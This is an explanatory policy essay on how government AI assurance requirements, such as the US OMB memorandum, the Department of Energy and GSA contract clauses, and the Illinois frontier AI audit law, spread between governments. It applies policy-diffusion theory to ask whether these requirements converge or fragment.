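# Whether AI assurance requirements spread between governments and converge or fragment

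## What an AI assurance requirement is and how buying rules enforce one

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system, or the company that develops it, meets stated claims about safety, security or reliability. An assurance requirement is a rule or contract term that obliges a supplier to provide such evidence. A legislature can put one in a statute, or a government can make one a procurement criterion, which a company must meet to win or keep a public contract. Governments increasingly use such criteria when they buy AI, but their requirements vary. Whether those requirements are becoming more alike, and what it costs if they are not, depends first on what each government asks for.

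In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, assurance means ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is, and the firm that developed the system may do that work itself. According to *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the same government, organisations in Britain use the term differently from one another, and British usage differs from usage elsewhere.

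A hospital that wants a chatbot to advise patients might come across five things described as AI assurance. A standard is a written specification of what a system or company should do, or of how to test it. It might require the chatbot to send anyone who describes a stroke to an emergency ward. An evaluation is a measurement, such as running 500 invented conversations and counting how often the chatbot misses a stroke. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The hospital's auditor would want to know whether the company ran all 500 conversations and whether it left out any bad results. A certificate is the formal recognition that often follows an audit,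 as *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) explains, and a buyer can rely on it without reading the audit. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one use in one place, perhaps because a nurse reads every conversation within ten minutes.

A buyer who asks for assurance without specifying the kind could receive any of these, and a seller's own test results are much weaker evidence than an outsider's audit of them.

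### One requirement, from solicitation to termination

Most of the steps are documented in a recent case at the US Department of Energy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that satisfy two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies run themselves, turned the order into instructions for buyers in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The energy department then wrote contract text and issued it to its contracting officers on 8 May 2026 in its own *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The neutrality principle is a political choice and has little to do with safety as most people use the word. Truth-seeking means accuracy and honesty about uncertainty, which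 are matters of reliability. A requirement about cyberattacks would go through much the same contract steps.

The department office that wants the system first completes an impact assessment and rates the system low, moderate or high impact. For a high-impact system, the chief AI officer has to agree in writing, and lawyers and cybersecurity staff have to clear it before the department awards a contract.

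The solicitation, the document that invites bids, comes next. It should set minimum accuracy thresholds and ask bidders for a plan to test for and reduce bias, documentation of the model, an account of where the data came from, and security certifications. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) distinguishes demands used as a floor, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, from those used as a discriminator, which only improve a bidder's rating. Tillipman argues that a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because bidders change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate, and that it can later become a floor.

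The supplier has to provide documentation, and OMB set a minimum of four items: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (the developer's summary of matters such as training, known risks and test scores), guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about outputs. The energy department's clause also requires the supplier to test for systematic bias and, if the government asks, to describe the system prompts and safety policies that shape the model's behaviour and the adversarial testing it did before deployment.

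The requirement's provisions for checking compliance are thin. The department wants validation tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before a system goes into use, but it does not say who should run them. The contractor runs the bias evaluations, hands over summary results on request, and re-verifies its own compliance, normally once a year. Much of the evaluation the department receives is therefore the contractor's own, and an audit happens only if the department arranges one. Hickok (2026) similarly criticised the OMB memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

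The payment terms are stricter. Under the clause, the government is obliged to accept and pay for the work only if the supplier complies. OMB had told agencies to label such terms as material, so that they could terminate a contract for default if a supplier refused to correct a failure. When the department finds a material failure, it sends a written notice, and the supplier gets a set period to carry out a corrective plan at its own expense. If that does not work, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the supplier's past-performance evaluation, or terminate the contract. Tillipman points out that a supplier can also face a claim under the False Claims Act, the federal law against false demands for payment, if it certifies compliance on a material point and turns out to be wrong because of a fault in its AI supply chain.

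The supplier must also put the clause into its subcontracts at every tier. A newer clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has a narrower version of this requirement. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the newer clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and extends to subcontractors that do AI work on language models processing government data.

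The energy department's coverage leaves out national security systems, ordinary office software with a little AI in it, and, for now, the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. That last exclusion is a large gap for this department.

Governments can also require assurance by statute, as Illinois did in July 2026 for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, starting in 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum is 0.6 per cent of the revenue threshold,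 so a frozen federal contract could easily cost a developer more. But a supplier can avoid a buyer's evidence requirements by not bidding, while the Illinois audit duty applies to any developer above the threshold, whether or not it sells to the state.

### Four things that can converge

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice changes the likelihood or content of another's. Researchers commonly name four mechanisms: learning from evidence, competition for trade or investment, coercion by a stronger party, and emulation, which means adopting a policy because respected or similar governments have it, regardless of what is known about its effects. Convergence means that different governments' requirements become more similar over time. Fragmentation means that requirements differ in ways that prevent evidence accepted by one government from satisfying another. Diffusion does not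 always lead to convergence, because a government can borrow a rule and change much of it. Convergence can also happen without diffusion, when two buyers independently ask the same question about the same product.

Governments can agree on principles, such as that AI should be secure, on the documents a supplier must hand over, on test methods and pass marks, and on accepting results from each other's testers (mutual recognition). Each of these is harder to agree on than the one before, and agreement on the first two is weak evidence of agreement on the others.

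Suppose two countries, Norland and Estmark, each want a language model to answer questions about tax. Both have published the principle that government AI must be secure, and both ask bidders for a model card and a report on attempts to trick the model into leaking taxpayers' data. Norland's testers try each attack once and allow up to 3 per cent to succeed. Estmark's testers try each attack ten times, count it as a success if any try works, and allow up to 10 per cent. A model that leaks data on 2 per cent of single tries passes in Norland. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one in ten works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, so the same model fails in Estmark despite the higher limit. Estmark also accepts results only from its own laboratories, so even the supplier of a better model would pay for two rounds of testing.

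Testers choose how many tries to allow an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when given ten tries. It also observed, in November 2025, that governments and international bodies had set up only a small number of governance frameworks for general-purpose AI. The frameworks it described dealt largely with transparency and risk assessment, which are mostly matters of principle and paperwork.

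Two American law firms describe the Illinois act in nearly opposite terms. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an addition to a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it as further evidence of a common state model, because its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. Both readings hold up, since the three states ask for similar things from similar companies, but only Illinois requires an outsider to check compliance.

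Recognition of foreign results looks furthest away, at least in Washington. OMB's list of extra information that agencies may request includes any change a vendor made to a model to comply with another government's regulation. This is only a request for disclosure, but it means vendors may have to explain their compliance abroad, whereas mutual recognition would let them use it as a credential.

Two claims about these purchasing criteria need testing. The first is that they spread between governments by emulation and converge. The second is that divergent national criteria raise compliance costs and weaken the pressure on developers. The claims are hard to reconcile if convergence is complete, because no divergence would remain to raise costs. Both can be true if governments copy one another's principles and document lists, which are easy to copy, but keep their own tests and laboratories.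 The second claim also combines two effects that might not occur together. Two rounds of testing plainly cost more than one, but it is much less clear that they weaken the pressure, since a developer that has to satisfy Estmark might build its model to Estmark's criteria and sell the same model in Norland.

### Why researchers proposed procurement for frontier AI

Moreira Tomei and colleagues class procurement with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as market mechanisms, which enforce themselves by directing money towards the conduct they are meant to encourage. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues worry that markets alone will not make every developer submit to audits, and that a direct mandate could burden innovators without improving safety enough to justify it. They present procurement as a possible middle ground. A government would require an audit before buying AI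 services for high-stakes sectors such as health and defence, and would specify the risks to cover, the accreditation of the auditors and the level of assurance.

That last item refers to a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A health ministry that required level 2 in a contract would have been asking for more than any developer was used to providing. Brundage and colleagues expect such contracts to enlarge the market for auditors and produce findings that governments could use when deciding on wider rules.

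Tillipman notes that agency purchasing teams generally cannot test a frontier model from scratch, so they rely on someone else's assessment. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already recommended third-party auditors to make up for missing staff and skills. Because compliance audits are costly, CSET wanted the government to reserve them for systems in riskier categories.

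A second proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-deployment evaluation and approval for release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, would help develop the evaluation methods. The advocacy group also wanted Congress to write these requirements into law, because the next administration could easily reverse an executive order.

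*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on why AI assessment lags in the Global South, argues that procurement demands survive political cycles better than standalone AI statutes. Recent American experience suggests otherwise, at least for rules that rest on executive memoranda. In April 2025 the Trump administration rescinded and replaced its predecessor's guidance on buying AI, and the OMB memorandum behind the energy department's clause lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The paper also warns that regions without accreditation bodies may import certifiers from richer countries, which is a reason for a government to hesitate before accepting foreign results.

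The main limit of the procurement route, as Brundage and colleagues concede, is that not all frontier developers sell to government agencies. It is uncertain how far demand from insurers, investors and business customers would fill that gap. Some developers put little weight on selling to anyone, and Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example.

Subcontracting rules close part of the gap. A developer that never signs a federal contract can still be subject to federal terms through a cloud platform or software integrator that does, as Tillipman describes. The government has less leverage over such a developer, though. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it can get depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only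 internally, so a developer that sells one modest product to a health ministry could have its strongest unreleased system examined. A developer with no government customers, direct or indirect, would not have to be audited under any of these contracts.

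## The theory of how policies spread between governments

A contract clause binds only the companies that sell to one government, but it would put pressure on much more of the industry if other governments adopted it too. Political scientists have studied for decades why governments copy one another. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) opens a set of articles on how free markets and democracy spread in the late twentieth century. It covers influence that passes directly between governments and influence that passes through international organisations and private bodies.

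The rival explanation is that governments facing the same problem choose similar policies independently. This is a serious possibility for AI, because a few developers sell the same models to many governments, and news of a bad incident reaches all of them in the same week. The number of countries with liberal policies rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and researchers associate this S-shaped curve with diffusion. But a shared shock could produce the same curve if some governments react faster than others. Better evidence comes from who adopts a rule, when they adopt it, and how closely its text follows an earlier one. Simmons and colleagues proposed tests for who adopts and when, but how each mechanism should affect the wording is inferred from its causal steps.

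### Learning, competition and coercion

In policy learning, one government tries a policy, officials elsewhere see how it turned out, and they adopt it if the results make them more confident that it works. Economists model this as Bayesian updating, in which people revise a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose officials in Estmark think there is a 30 per cent chance that outside testing reduces leaks of taxpayers' data. If testing works, a country that adopts it has an 80 per cent chance of reporting fewer leaks the next year. If it does not work, the chance is still 40 per cent, because leaks rise and fall anyway. If Norland adopts testing and reports fewer leaks, the officials' estimate rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 46 per cent. The same result from a second country raises it to 63 per cent.

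Suppose the second country has no results yet and adopted the rule only because Norland did. Estmark learns almost nothing from that adoption, and an official who counts it as a good report will be too confident. Simmons and colleagues warn that updating does not guarantee that governments end up with the truth. Governments that follow a few leaders and set aside their own knowledge can move as a herd. Officials also cannot study every case, so they tend to look at striking successes and at countries they already talk to.

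If policies spread through learning, a wave of adoptions should follow a policy's measurable success but not its failure. The policy's text should also change as it spreads, because a government that has studied the results can keep what worked and drop the rest.

Governments can learn little so far from each other's AI assurance requirements. The US energy department's clause is only months old, and the first Illinois audits have not happened yet. Officials elsewhere can already find out whether suppliers still bid and how much work the paperwork takes, but it will be years before anyone can tell whether the evidence made a system safer. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of antismoking laws in 675 American cities, Shipan and Volden (2008) treated wide adoption by other cities as an opportunity to learn where success is hard to measure. They justified this by pointing out that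 few cities had repealed their laws and that health research had found such laws effective. Neither kind of support exists yet for AI assurance.

Competition can lead a government to change a policy it was content with, because a rival's change has made keeping it economically costly. In the usual story, countries regulate at similar levels until one of them cuts regulation, investors move there, and the others cut too for fear of losing jobs. This requires that the policy affects trade or investment, that the effect arrives soon enough for politicians to care, and that governments know who their rivals are. Simmons and colleagues criticise studies that use a country's general openness to trade as a measure of competitive pressure. They would instead check whether its policy follows those of the particular countries that sell similar goods or attract similar investors.

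Those conditions fit a law on AI developers better than they fit a procurement rule. A government that requires every developer to pay for audits might lose a laboratory to a neighbour, while one that asks only its own suppliers for an audit risks fewer bids, higher prices or a longer wait for the newest model. It could respond by dropping the criterion, or by asking for whatever a larger buyer already asks for, since suppliers will have the audit documents ready. Shipan and Volden allow for this second response, as they expect competition to make adoption more likely where a jurisdiction gains from matching its neighbours, as it does with infrastructure. But the criterion would then pass from large buyers to small ones, whereas Simmons and colleagues expect competitive influence to run mainly between economic equals.

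Coercion requires a stronger party that wants the policy, a weaker one that would rather not have it, and something the stronger party controls, such as loans or access to a market. A researcher who suspects coercion has to name the party applying pressure, show that it favoured the policy, and identify the means it used. If coercion is the cause, the governments that adopt the policy should be those that depend most on that party. It is hard to establish that they were unwilling, because some governments accept loans from the International Monetary Fund precisely so that someone else will impose policies they already want.

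Coercion also takes softer forms. A large country can set a standard and leave others little choice but to join, as smaller financial centres did with the Basel Accord on bank regulation. A higher authority can also use coercion to stop a policy from spreading. Several American states barred their cities from writing their own smoking rules, which sharply reduced adoption in the cities that Shipan and Volden studied. A national law that forbade provinces to regulate AI would likewise show up as fewer provinces adopting AI rules.

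When one government coerces another into adopting a policy, the adopted text should be closest to the stronger government's version on the points that government checks. For AI assurance, the obvious means of coercion would be a condition attached to something else, such as access to shared defence systems. A foreign company that accepts American terms because it works under an American prime contractor is also under pressure, but no policy has spread between governments unless the company's own government changes a rule.

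### Emulation and the three pressures towards similarity

Shipan and Volden separate learning from emulation, which they call imitation. A learner looks at an action and its consequences, while an imitator looks at the actor and wants to resemble it. Their example of learning is a child who avoids a hot burner after watching someone else touch it, and their example of imitation is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

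Governments might copy one another for several reasons. One school of sociologists holds that policymakers usually cannot be sure which of two policies is better, so they rely on prevailing ideas of what a modern state does. Another explanation, from the psychology of reference groups, is that people copy those they regard as peers, and governments may see countries with the same language, history or religion as peers. A community of specialists can also persuade a government by argument alone, without threats or evidence from abroad.

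Much of this thinking came from the study of organisations. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, a reprint of their 1983 article, argue that once a set of organisations has become a recognisable field, the organisations paradoxically grow more alike as the people who run them make rational attempts to change them. They call this growing likeness isomorphism and trace it to three pressures.

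Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organisation depends on, and it grows as resources become more centralised. An agency that receives all its money from one finance ministry will probably use that ministry's forms. Coercive pressure overlaps with coercion between governments, but it also operates inside a single country. Mimetic pressure arises when an organisation has unclear goals or does not understand its technology well, which makes copying a respected organisation easier than working out an answer. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next.

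AI assurance fits the conditions for mimetic pressure well. "Trustworthy" is an ambiguous goal, and testers have not agreed on how many tries to give an attacker. An official in a small ministry who invents a pass mark has to defend it, while one who borrows it from an admired government can cite that government, whether or not it had a good reason for the choice. Officials therefore choose which text to copy by the prestige of its source, and they copy more of it when they are more uncertain. Normative pressure could also spread requirements, since the lawyers, auditors and safety researchers who advise on AI contracts form a small international group.

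Expert influence is easy to overestimate, though. Latin American governments that liberalised their economies had often sent officials to study at the University of Chicago, but Simmons and colleagues point out that the governments may have done so because they already wanted liberal policies. A ministry that seconds staff to a foreign AI testing institute may likewise have already decided which policies it wants.

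*On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices*, by Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, reports an experiment in which individual public employees chose between two systems that performed equally well. They leaned towards the one backed by coercive, mimetic or normative pressure. Such pressure would matter most where nobody can measure which of two requirements works better, as is currently the case with assurance requirements.

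Timing is the best way to tell emulation from learning. An imitator has no reason to wait for results, so Shipan and Volden expected imitation to come quickly or not at all. In their data, the influence of a larger neighbour's law had roughly halved after two years, while the influence of learning and competition faded less. They also expected small cities to imitate more, because large cities have more professional governments and are often the ones others admire. If AI purchasing criteria spread by emulation, small governments should copy large ones within months, well before anyone has published an evaluation.

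### Why labels can match when practice does not

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how an organisation can adopt a structure without doing what the structure implies. They distinguish formal structure, meaning the offices, written policies and programmes, from daily work. Some formal structures become "myths", which everyone takes for granted as the proper way to pursue a goal, whether or not they improve results. An organisation that adopts one looks responsible, attracts resources and is more likely to survive. It can also defend itself against a charge of negligence, which matters a lot to a public buyer of AI.

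Following the myth often conflicts with getting the work done. Organisations deal with this by decoupling, or keeping the formal structure separate from the work. Managers then rely on confidence and good faith rather than inspection, which would expose the gap. In an AI contract, the agency can decouple by writing a testing requirement and never reading the results, and the supplier can decouple by writing the report without changing how it builds models.

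Suppose a third country, Osterland, wants to appear serious about AI and copies Norland's requirement for "independent adversarial testing" word for word. Norland has forty testers, but Osterland has none, so its contracting officers accept a letter in which the supplier describes its own tests. The wording of the two requirements has converged, but assurance would still be fragmented, because Norland could not rely on Osterland's letter and the supplier would have to repeat the process to sell in Norland.

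Emulation tends to produce decoupling because the copied parts differ in cost and visibility. A title or a list of documents is public and almost free, and it brings the imitating government the recognition it wanted. Laboratories and staff are expensive, and outsiders seldom see them. Decoupling need not involve bad faith. Simmons and colleagues describe research on labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries, because the others lacked the money. Decoupling does not prove emulation either, since a government under coercion has just as much reason to sign and do little. A rule that exists only on paper may also be enforced later, when a losing bidder or a new minister insists on it.

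### When spread leads to convergence

Gilardi (2016), using a definition from the political scientists Holzinger and Knill, treats convergence as an outcome that can prompt a study of diffusion but is not what such a study examines. Researchers have confused the two. According to *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, many who followed DiMaggio and Powell treated similarity as the cause of diffusion, although the theory described it as a possible result.

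Some measures of similarity can also suggest convergence when the gaps between countries have not narrowed. Simmons and colleagues divided the standard deviation of a policy across countries by its average, and found that this ratio fell substantially for privatisation, financial openness and democracy. Suppose three countries require zero, two and four assurance documents from AI suppliers, and each then adds four more. The gaps between them stay the same, but the ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.27 because the average has risen. The ratio also doesn't measure whether any country accepts another's documents.

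Each mechanism leads to convergence under different conditions. Learning does so when governments want similar things and see the same evidence, but sensible officials in different circumstances will learn to do different things. Coercion makes policies alike within one power's sphere of influence, so two rival powers would produce two clusters of similar policies. Competition favours similarity when suppliers reward it, and emulation does so when governments admire the same leader. If European ministries copied Brussels and Asian ones copied Singapore, each group could converge internally while the two groups' policies grew less alike. Even during the worldwide move to liberal policies, regions took different paths.

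### Bradford's conditions, applied to a government buyer

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the Union's borders. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarizes the theory, which comes mainly from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The de jure effect occurs when other governments write similar laws, as Brazil did after the Union's data protection regulation. The de facto effect occurs when companies apply the European rule everywhere because one product for all markets is cheaper. The effect depends on a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a preference for strict standards, producers who cannot easily take their business elsewhere (inelasticity), and products that companies cannot cheaply make in separate versions for Europe and other markets (non-divisibility).

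A procurement criterion meets some of these conditions better than others. The relevant market is the government's own spending on AI, which for most countries is probably a small part of a large developer's sales. Enforcement is weak where the buyer relies on the contractor's own evaluations, as the energy department largely does. Strictness is easier to achieve, since a buyer can often set a high standard without waiting for a legislature, although it may receive fewer bids as a result.

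Government buyers differ most from regulators in inelasticity, or how hard their requirements are to escape. A company can escape a procurement criterion by declining to bid, and still sell to every bank and hospital in the same city, but it can escape a European law only by leaving the whole European market. Even when a procurement criterion reaches the company through a cloud platform's subcontracting terms, escaping it costs much less than leaving that market.

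Whether a company can meet a criterion for one government alone depends on what the criterion covers. A developer can write a special system prompt or add a filter for one government without changing anyone else's version, and it can prepare a report that only one buyer sees. Training a separate frontier model for one customer would be very expensive, so a criterion about how the model was trained would probably affect all customers. An audit of the whole company, of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, cannot be limited to one contract. Most of what American agencies now ask for is documentation, which requires little change to the product.

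So the de facto effect of present buying rules is likely to be modest, and a more intrusive rule would have more reach if companies accepted it. The de jure effect does not depend on companies, because another ministry can copy a clause the day after publication, even if no developer has ever bid under it. De jure copying is a result of the other mechanisms rather than a separate one. A government might copy the European data rules because it respects the Union as a regulator, which is emulation, or because it wants data to keep flowing to and from Europe, which is closer to competition or coercion.

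Crum doubts that the EU's AI Act will repeat the success of its data protection rules. Those rules built on established privacy law, whereas the risks of AI are much more uncertain and the Act is largely procedural and open-ended. Crum thinks the theory of experimentalist governance fits better. In this theory, governments that share broad aims try their own methods, watch one another and borrow selectively, and no one sets the rule for everybody. Contracts would suit this approach because an agency can rewrite its terms at the next purchase. But the approach works only if governments publish what happened, and a supplier's test results are often shared only with the buyer.

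### An objection to the list of four

Some political scientists think this list of four mechanisms is badly made. Researchers assembled it from earlier studies without deriving it from any principle. As a result, only emulation allows for shared norms, while the other three assume calculating governments, and only coercion allows for inequality between governments. Each term also covers several theories. Learning can mean one official revising their beliefs or a group of experts agreeing on what counts as knowledge, and emulation is often a label for whatever the other mechanisms don't explain. Researchers therefore use the same evidence for different mechanisms. Geography is a well-known example, since a neighbouring country may be a rival, a source of information or a model to admire.

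The critics propose a replacement based on two distinctions. The first is whether governments calculate their interests or act on shared beliefs and identities. The second is whether the parties are equals or, where beliefs matter, whether the competing policies are. These give four types, each with two pathways.

Interest-driven diffusion occurs between legally equal governments, which exchange information about a common problem or react when another country's policy undermines their own. Rights-driven diffusion works through legal inequality, as when a higher court orders a change or an organisation sets conditions for membership. In ideology-driven diffusion, international party families or coalitions of campaigners carry competing beliefs across borders. Recognition-driven diffusion occurs when one policy has higher standing than its competitors, either because experts have ranked it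 as best practice or because its promoters have a ready-made answer when the public suddenly demands action.

For AI assurance, this improves on the old list in two ways. First, it leaves open how a government responds to a neighbour's troublesome rule. The government may agree a joint standard, a possibility that the word "competition" obscures. Second, it splits emulation into separate mechanisms. The American requirement that AI models be ideologically neutral would most plausibly spread between governments with similar politics, and mainly after elections. A method for testing resistance to hackers would spread because of the reputation of the people who devised it, and firms that sell audits might promote it whenever an incident reached the news.

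But the scheme is meant for relations within and among liberal democracies, and it defines inequality between governments in legal terms. A threat to withhold computer chips, with no treaty behind it, does not obviously fit, and neither does much of what happens between the United States, China and smaller countries. The older list handles such threats better, and most of the statistical research on earlier standards uses it. It therefore remains the more practical way to sort the evidence, provided that anyone who finds "emulation" then asks whether admiration, expertise or politics caused it.

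### Predictions for AI assurance requirements

The table shows the pattern to expect if each mechanism is the main one at work, compared with the pattern if governments choose independently. Real cases will mix these mechanisms. Timing and the identity of the adopters are the most useful evidence for telling learning from emulation, and the wording of the requirements helps to tell diffusion from coincidence.

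| Mechanism | Who adopts | When | Wording | Practice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Governments with a similar problem and staff able to judge results | After evidence of success appears; adoption slows if results are bad | Adapted, keeping the tests and pass marks that worked | Substantial, because officials want the effect |
| Competition | Buyers that share suppliers, or countries that court the same developers | Soon after a rival or a major buyer moves, and again when it changes course | Alike on whatever affects suppliers' costs, such as accepted certificates | Follows suppliers' costs, and may loosen |
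| Coercion | Governments that depend on a stronger one that favours the requirement | Around a negotiation or deadline | Close on the points the stronger party checks | Thin where nobody checks; may lapse when pressure ends |
| Emulation | Smaller governments, and peers or members of the same expert networks | Within months of a prestigious government's move, before results exist; then fades | Principles, titles and document lists nearly identical | Uneven, often with little testing behind the label |
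| Independent choice | Governments that face the same problem, whatever their ties | After a shared event, with no consistent leader | Similar topics in different words | Follows domestic needs and budgets |

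## What government contracts for AI now require

If governments copy one another's rules for buying AI, the copying should show in the texts. The texts can be compared on four points: what triggers the rule, what evidence the supplier must provide, who checks it, and what happens if the supplier doesn't meet the requirements. The United States has the most detailed contract terms, and it has rewritten them twice in a year. The European Union and Canada base their requirements mainly on what officials use AI for. Britain, Australia, Japan and Singapore rely more on guidance, optional clauses and voluntary tests.

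### What American agencies must ask for

The rules for most American agencies come from OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025 to carry out the president's order on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The memorandum covers any large language model an agency buys, whatever the intended use. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable, and it exempts tools that a contractor uses for its own administration. An agency that takes a model under a free, open-source licence is exempt from the contract requirements but should still check the model against the two principles before using it.

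The contract requirements applied immediately to new solicitations. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts.

The four minimum documents, which the energy department's clause requires from its suppliers, involve very little new work. OMB says the original developer typically writes the acceptable use policy, and it accepts a general inbox as the channel for complaints. The test scores in a model or system card come from tests the developer chose and ran. A supplier can meet the minimum without testing anything for the government.

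An agency that needs more information, perhaps because the public will use the model, can choose from a longer list of optional disclosures. It can ask what the developer did to keep answers factual, which outputs the filters block, what the system prompts tell the model to do when reliable information is incomplete, and whether any training took place abroad. It can also ask for evaluation details, including the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, as well as what controls customers get and what a reseller has added to someone else's model.

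OMB told agencies to keep these requests relevant to the two principles and, where practicable, to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The list is therefore of little use to an official who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. However, a footnote lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, if the solicitation includes suitable criteria.

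OMB's optional disclosure item on changes made for other governments refers to "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which, read literally, includes Illinois and California as well as the European Union. But it covers only changes to the model or its settings, so a developer that retrains its model or adds a filter for a foreign regulator has something to disclose, while one that satisfies the regulator with an audit report does not. OMB attached no penalty to the answer. The likely risk for a vendor is that an official sees a change made for a foreign regulator as an ideological judgment and asks the vendor to undo it.

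### The General Services Administration clause, from March to October

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the catalogue contracts through which many federal agencies buy commercial products, so its standard terms reach many suppliers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, covered contracts for all kinds of AI and overrode any conflicting commercial terms. Three of its provisions went well beyond OMB's memorandum.

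Contractors could use only American AI systems. The ban also covered any AI component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled, so a contractor could not have used an American product that contained a French open-source model.

The contractor would also have had to give the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose, and the system could not have refused a request on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. OMB makes agencies collect each developer's acceptable use policy, but under this draft the policy would have had little force against the agency that collected it. GSA added that the provision did not require suppliers to retrain models or change their weights. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off a filter or rewrite a system prompt that blocked an agency's request, but could have left in place refusals that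 came from training.

The third provision made OMB's optional question about other governments a standing requirement. Within 30 days of winning a contract, the contractor had to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured the system to comply with a framework from outside the federal government. The draft covered commercial frameworks as well as regulation, so a change made to earn a private certificate would have had to be disclosed.

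The March draft also gave the government the right to run automated assessments of the deployed system at any time, using its own benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chose. The contractor had to supply the tools for this, and the government did not have to reveal its benchmarks or methods.

After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a much-changed draft in the Federal Register on 17 June, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until 3 August. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), written for the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the two drafts. The new draft applied only where a language model processed government data, but it covered all the contracts GSA administers, not just its catalogue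 contracts. It dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. It would let the government use the system only for the work in the contract or order, with the features the supplier already sold commercially. GSA kept the duty to disclose changes made for other governments.

The ban on foreign AI became a duty to "maximize" the use of American models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), companies incorporated in the United States and subject to U.S. law must develop, manage and operate these models, which must be free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code or published research, became acceptable if they introduced no security or foreign control risk.

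GSA tightened the neutrality requirement, however. The March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, but the June draft required contractors to ensure that the model followed them. In return, contractors got some procedural protection. According to Crowell & Moring, a supplier would owe the cost of removing the system only if it failed to fix a problem after specific written notice, and would not have to hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets.

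The version in force since 19 October is a class deviation, a standing departure from GSA's acquisition regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a report for the trade news site FedScoop, lists what GSA changed after June. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and generally not when a contractor uses AI internally. It covers document and productivity software with a built-in language model.

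The American-only rule remains in a weaker form. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the October text still has requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Contractors do not have to pass these down to open-source components or to fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exemption does not cover models whose developers release only the weights, as is common.

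The licence for any lawful purpose appears to be permanently gone, since Will does not report its return among the changes after June. Will also does not report that GSA dropped the duty to disclose changes made for other governments. That duty is less important because OMB's memorandum lets an agency ask about such changes anyway.

GSA also weakened its neutrality requirements. It removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, and contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the government can still ask for documents and testing methods tied to the neutrality principles, and can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic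 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Until the government publishes a test for it, a supplier cannot know in advance whether its model would pass.

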